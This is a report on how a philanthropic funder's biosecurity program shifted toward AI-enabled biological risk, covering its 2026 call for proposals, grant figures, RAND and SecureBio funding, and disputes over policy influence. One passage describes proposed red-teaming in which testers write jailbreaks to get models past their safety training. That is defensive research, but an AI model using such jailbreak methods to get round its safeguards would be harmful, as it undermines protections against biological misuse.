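The physical argument is weaker for mirror bacteria, which might spread through soil and dust. Masks can't stop soil from releasing bacteria, so someone wearing a respirator would get only the hundredfold protection, and Snyder-Beattie was less confident that this would be enough. The plan also assumes that people would wear the equipment properly, which he thought they would if infection meant certain death.

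The plan suits the AI threat well, but it was not a response to AI. Its pillars correspond to four of the six areas on a list he and Alley published in January 2022, before ChatGPT. He argued for it mainly by citing the Soviet weapons program and mirror bacteria. The plan also differed from what his team was funding at the time. In the interview where he promoted the four pillars, he confirmed that most of the money was going to prevention. He added that the plan could absorb much more funding and might need a broader group of philanthropists.

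### The 2026 call for proposals

Coefficient Giving divided the work it wanted to fund into four categories.

- **Transmission suppression** covers physical protection, especially against airborne pathogens. Ideas include filters made from household textiles and an air-freshener gel that disinfects a room.
- **Tech safeguards and governance** covers limits on dangerous technology, such as synthesis screening and classifiers that detect misuse of AI models.
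- **Policy and advocacy** includes lobbying for respirator stockpiles, for enforceable screening laws in the US and EU, and for rules to keep mirror life out of reach.
- **Field-building** pays for fellowships, events and media to bring more people into the field.

The call lists 28 hypothetical projects under these headings, and eight involve AI. Seven of those eight are all the projects listed under tech safeguards and governance, and the other is a policy project on both mirror biology and AI. Four of the 28 mention mirror life. None of the six ideas for transmission suppression mentions AI.

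This report defines the category by the funder's reasons, so it includes synthesis screening. Coefficient Giving describes most work in its tech safeguards category as reducing the chance that AI helps malicious groups, through measures applied either to AI systems or to technologies such as DNA synthesis. Sandbrink had made the same connection in 2023. Synthesis screening was an old biosecurity project that gained a new justification, which can make a change in reasons look like a larger change in activity.

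For grants specifically about AI and biology, the team prioritized evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action" when a model does well on them. One example it gave was a "rule-in" evaluation, a test hard enough that passing it would show that a model is dangerous. Righetti had complained in 2024 that existing tests could only rule danger out. The team also wanted to test whether models can help experts with novel dangerous pathogens, in trials like the recent ones with novices.

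The move from novices to experts makes sense because experts already have laboratory skills, but a clear answer will be harder to get. Researchers would presumably have the experts work with harmless substitutes, and an AI company could dispute whether success with a substitute proves anything about work with a dangerous biological agent.

The other priority is safeguards and red-teaming, which means trying to break those safeguards. Coefficient Giving suggested an organization that would regularly test whether a well-resourced group could get past AI companies' protections. Its testers might try to defeat identity checks or write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Another idea was to study whether developers could make knowledge of biological weapons especially hard to extract by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's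 answers.

For open-weight models, where such safeguards do not hold, the call proposes measuring how fast they are catching up on biological weapons capabilities and how much distillation contributes. It also proposes studying whether particular biological datasets are a bottleneck for dangerous design tools. Restricting the data might work if they are, but probably won't if larger models and more computing power can make up for missing data.

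Some technologies the program once favored are now outside its core priorities, including far-UVC, the only technology Berger named in his 2023 biosecurity summary, and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample such as wastewater instead of looking for known pathogens. Medical countermeasures that work against many threats are also outside the core priorities. Coefficient Giving said it was much less likely to fund proposals in these areas. Two of the four pillars, detection and medical countermeasures, had therefore lost priority within six months of the plan's publication.

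Coefficient Giving gave no reason for this in the call. Cost may be one, since detection could have taken up to $100 million a year, nearly everything the team then expected to give in 2026. For far-UVC, the reason may be speed. The call favors tools that people can use on short notice, and lamps need to be installed. By contrast, Snyder-Beattie said the US already has enough propylene glycol, a disinfectant vapor used in stage fog machines, to cover nearly all its industrial floor space. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* (2026), he still listed ultraviolet light with protective equipment and air filters among the cheap measures that could solve "the vast majority of existential biological risk".

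A call for proposals is also an imperfect guide to where money goes. Snyder-Beattie said in 2025 that his team made very few grants by reading applications and usually looked for people to run the projects it wanted. In August 2025, for example, he was looking for someone to lead a nonprofit that would manufacture and distribute protective equipment. By April 2026 the program had funded ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for workers who run critical infrastructure.

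### Money

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, published recent totals in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* in September 2026. Her AI figures cover technical safety, security and field-building.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| AI safety portfolio | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion in the full year |
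| Biosecurity as a percentage of AI | 17.9% | 18.5% | Not comparable |

Biosecurity spending more than doubled in 2025, but so did AI safety spending, and the gap between them grew from $138 million to $286 million. The 2026 figures for the two areas cover different periods, so they can't show whether biosecurity is falling behind until the year is over. Biosecurity spending so far is 15% of the AI safety figure. If it continued at the same pace through December, it would reach roughly $225 million, or 22% of $1 billion. The biosecurity team has already far exceeded its spring forecast of more than $100 million.

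Spending before 2024 is harder to establish. A copy of the program's web page, saved by Longterm Wiki in March 2026, lists total giving of more than $260 million across more than 140 grants. Subtracting Oehlsen's figures for 2024 and 2025 leaves about $165 million for 2015 through 2023, or about $18 million a year. This average is rough because the total may include early 2026 grants and omit others. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation of public grant records, is consistent with this estimate. In a discussion of the compilation, its compiler described a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, in which AI funding had risen while other catastrophic-risk areas had stayed about level for roughly five years.

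Those records are incomplete. Berger warned that the funder's database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. These other donors supplied about 15% of its funds in 2024. A commenter on the compilation thought the database might be missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The list of 24 grants also suggests that the records are incomplete, because its titles span three years but it adds up to little more than Oehlsen's total for 2024 alone.

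ChatGPT's release in November 2022 does not seem to have set off an immediate surge in biosecurity grants. Berger reported that spending on catastrophic risks as a whole had not increased much in 2023, when the funder concentrated on hiring. By then it had already decided to try to roughly double that spending over the next few years, partly because of AI progress and partly because the cryptocurrency-funded FTX Future Fund, a major backer of work on pandemics and AI, had collapsed in late 2022. Biosecurity funding would probably have grown somewhat even without concerns about chatbots and pathogens.

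Coefficient Giving's total giving also rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and Oehlsen described large increases in global health and farm animal welfare for 2026. Biosecurity grew faster than total giving in 2025, rising from roughly 4.5% of the total to about 6.5%. Oehlsen did not divide the biosecurity totals by subject, so it is unclear how much of that growth went to AI-enabled risk.

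## How the work was shared with the AI programs, and the dispute over influence

The biosecurity budget covers only part of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI and biology, because its AI programs paid for many early tests of what models could do. Two teams made the AI grants. The technical AI safety team funded research on AI models, including ways to test them. The AI governance and policy team, under Luke Muehlhauser, funded work on laws and company policies, and training for people who might write them.

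### Tests of AI models

In 2023 the AI program asked for proposals for benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, for AI agents. The technical team spent roughly $25 million on such benchmarks in 2024, close to the $30 million that the entire biosecurity program committed that year. Berger did not say how much of the $25 million went to tests involving biology, but even a modest share would have been significant relative to the biosecurity program's commitments.

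One grant from the call was plainly about biology. In March 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $2,946,250 over two years to FutureHouse, a nonprofit that aims to build AI systems capable of semi-autonomous scientific research. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* gives the purpose as testing how well language models can do biology research and development. If the grant was part of the $25 million, it made up about 12% of that total. A benchmark like this can reveal a danger, but it can also help a developer make its models better at biology, which is close to FutureHouse's own mission.

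The AI program later issued a second call, this one for better capability tests, including benchmarks relevant to global catastrophic risks. In it, Coefficient Giving argued that such tests were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Righetti had made much the same complaint about biological tests.

### SecureBio and RAND

For SecureBio, the pattern was the reverse. The biosecurity program gave it about $9.4 million in four grants between November 2022 and February 2025:

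- $1,420,937 over three years for research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology (November 2022)
- $570,000 for a project on early warning of new pathogens (August 2023)
- $4 million over three years in general support (November 2024)
- $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which develops early warning systems based on genetic sequencing (February 2025)

The AI program gave SecureBio about $55,000. In March 2025 the program paid $37,000 for a study of how a group of experts would do on the Virology Capabilities Test. Earlier work on the test had compared AI models with virologists working alone, and a model that beats most individual virologists might still lose to a team of them. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* also lists $18,550 for an online dashboard of models' scores on biology tests.

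Besides any general support it spent on AI, SecureBio had money from the AI Safety Fund, which helped pay for developing the virology test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The fund gave SecureBio a grant to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum is the AI companies' own industry body, so this alternative to Open Philanthropy's funding also had a conflict of interest.

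The AI program was the larger funder of RAND. Most of the money came as gifts that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion.

| Date | Amount | Program | Stated use | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | AI | Technology policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |
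| October 2023 | $10.5 million | AI | Policy training, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a China research center | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | AI | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 | $5 million | AI | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | $6 million | AI | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
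| May 2025 | $2.5 million | AI | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | AI | Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities | Longterm Wiki |

The grants total $42 million from the AI program and $14 million from biosecurity. Snyder-Beattie recommended the biosecurity gift, which was $10 million when journalists first reported it. Muehlhauser or his colleague Trevor Levin recommended at least six of the seven AI grants. None of the stated uses for the AI money mentions biology, though Canary and the research funds could cover it, so it is unclear how much of the $42 million went to AI-enabled biological risk.

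According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, which gathers money from many donors, also raised about $38 million for Canary, of which about $17 million went to METR, RAND's partner in the work.

### Governance grants and a change of management

The governance team's contribution to biosecurity was mostly indirect. Its first open call for proposals, launched in 2024, covered six areas: technical governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Coefficient Giving named deliberate misuse of AI as one route to catastrophe but did not mention biology. Model evaluations appear under both technical governance and company policy. A rule requiring companies to test their models before release would help against biological weapons if the tests covered them, so the team could support biosecurity without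 making grants for it.

Some policy work was hard to assign to one program. Open Philanthropy gave Global Shield $2.32 million for advocacy on global catastrophic risks and labeled the grant as AI work, but the grant also appears in its list of biosecurity grants. The biosecurity program also funded training for policy staff, spending $286,000 on a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland. Open Philanthropy lists another $198,000 for a biosecurity workshop at Stanford that congressional staffers attended.

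Emily Oehlsen, who had led the global health side of the organization, took over supervision of biosecurity in mid-2024 and of AI in March 2025. Both programs already belonged to the Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio, which Howie Lempel was managing on an interim basis in early 2024, as Berger noted. Oehlsen's appointment restored joint supervision after a gap of less than a year, so it was not necessarily a merger prompted by AI-enabled biological risk.

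In its 2026 call, the biosecurity team asked for tests of AI models, which the technical AI safety team had been funding two years earlier. This is a better sign of change, but it also means that some of what looks like new AI work in biosecurity may have moved from one team to another. The governance side has been growing too, and Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

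### The case that one funder had too much influence

By the fall of 2023, Open Philanthropy was paying for research on AI-enabled biological risk, for think tanks that advised the government about it, and for some of the staff in government offices. 1a3orn's essay criticized the research, while Politico reported mainly on the think tanks and government staff.

That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office specialized in biosecurity, and a spokesperson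 for Young said the fellow had little to do with AI policy and was working mainly on a national commission on biotechnology.

One critic, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the focus on catastrophe would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also feared that licensing advanced AI would protect the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to fellows working on issues where their funder has policy interests. Other critics pointed to Open Philanthropy's connections with Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

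Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said rules for the most powerful models would impose costs mainly on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. That suggests Open Philanthropy helped shape who applied, at least at the start, but not that it told fellows what to do once they had a job.

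RAND is the more important case for biology. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed members of a network of policy groups a plan for licensing advanced AI and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. That September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially in biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

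RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions. The dates give this claim some support, because Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND in the same month as Alstott's email. Since 40 staffers had already seen the plan, it was probably under way before the money could have affected it. Matheny and Alstott had also already worked together in the Biden White House.

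The timing gives less support to the biological argument. Alstott testified four months before RAND published its controlled study of attack planning, so Congress heard serious warnings before anyone had good evidence on whether chatbots helped with such planning much more than the internet alone. Warnings about future models could still have been reasonable, but the experts giving them had little evidence yet.

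### The executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, whose main provisions on biological risk were in Section 4. Developers of very powerful models had to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The computing threshold for reporting was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for other models. The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could help people make biological and other weapons. It called for a federal framework for synthesis screening, and researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy DNA from suppliers that followed the framework.

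RAND helped write the order. In December 2023 Politico reported that some RAND employees worried that RAND had become a way to bring effective altruism into policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about existential risks. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with the Politico reporter, describes RAND staff as having shaped parts of the order. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Politico's finding that RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. He added that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

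Cruz's letter is useful for these details, but much of it is about an alleged plan to censor speech, and the biological provisions are not evidence of such a plan. Cruz also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of the AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, but neither company controlled Open Philanthropy.

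President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement, but his administration still supported synthesis screening. In May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the screening framework, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen their orders. Screening evidently appealed to people who did not support Biden's order, so it is hard to explain as the project of one donor's network.

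### The funder's reply, and what has changed since

Berger answered the criticism in his review of 2023. He welcomed the hard questions people were asking about the funder's role and said he would like more organizations and donors to get involved. He also said grantees and staff "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely catastrophic risks are and what to do about them.

This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy buys conclusions. RAND, for example, accepted its money and then published a result that weakened the case for worrying about the chatbots of the day. The answer is weaker against Raji, who wanted lawmakers to spend more time on other things, because people who disagree about whether AI will help someone cause a pandemic are still all studying pandemics.

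In the same review, Berger wrote that grantees had contributed to the executive order and that policymakers would have been slower to act without Open Philanthropy's earlier work. The disagreement is over whether this influence was legitimate. Politico's evidence shows that Open Philanthropy greatly increased the reach of people who already shared many of its concerns, but not that it dictated what they said or was trying to enrich Anthropic.

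Influence also had limits. Berger reported in 2025 that policymakers were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and cited the California governor's veto of a bill requiring developers to conduct risk assessments.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) made similar criticisms. It reported that Matheny, while in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan answered that he had followed all ethics rules and reported only to the president and senior White House staff. The story is mainly about limits on exporting chips to China, so it adds little on biology. The newspaper acknowledged that such ties don't prove donors control anyone, since donors often support people who already agree with them.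 It also reported that Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He would no longer profit personally, but the charity would still benefit if Anthropic's value rose while it held the stake.

SecureBio is now a better example of the overlap that worried critics in 2023, because it both measures the risk and advises governments about it. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that its AI team tripled in 2025 and won a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in documents about their models or risk management. Participants in a congressional hearing on AI and biology referred to the virology test throughout. The team also has a contract with the US government's center for AI standards, is part of another with the EU's AI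 Office, and licenses its tests to several AI companies.

Those customers make SecureBio less dependent on one philanthropist, and companies and governments would have little reason to keep using tests they considered worthless. But Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well a model's benchmark performance predicts real-world risk.

Berger's hope for more donors has partly come true. More than 20 other philanthropists have told Coefficient Giving that they want to hear about AI grants it recommends. This spreads the cost, but if the donors rely on the same staff for advice, they won't each add an independent opinion. Coefficient Giving has also reduced its internal checks to move faster. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.
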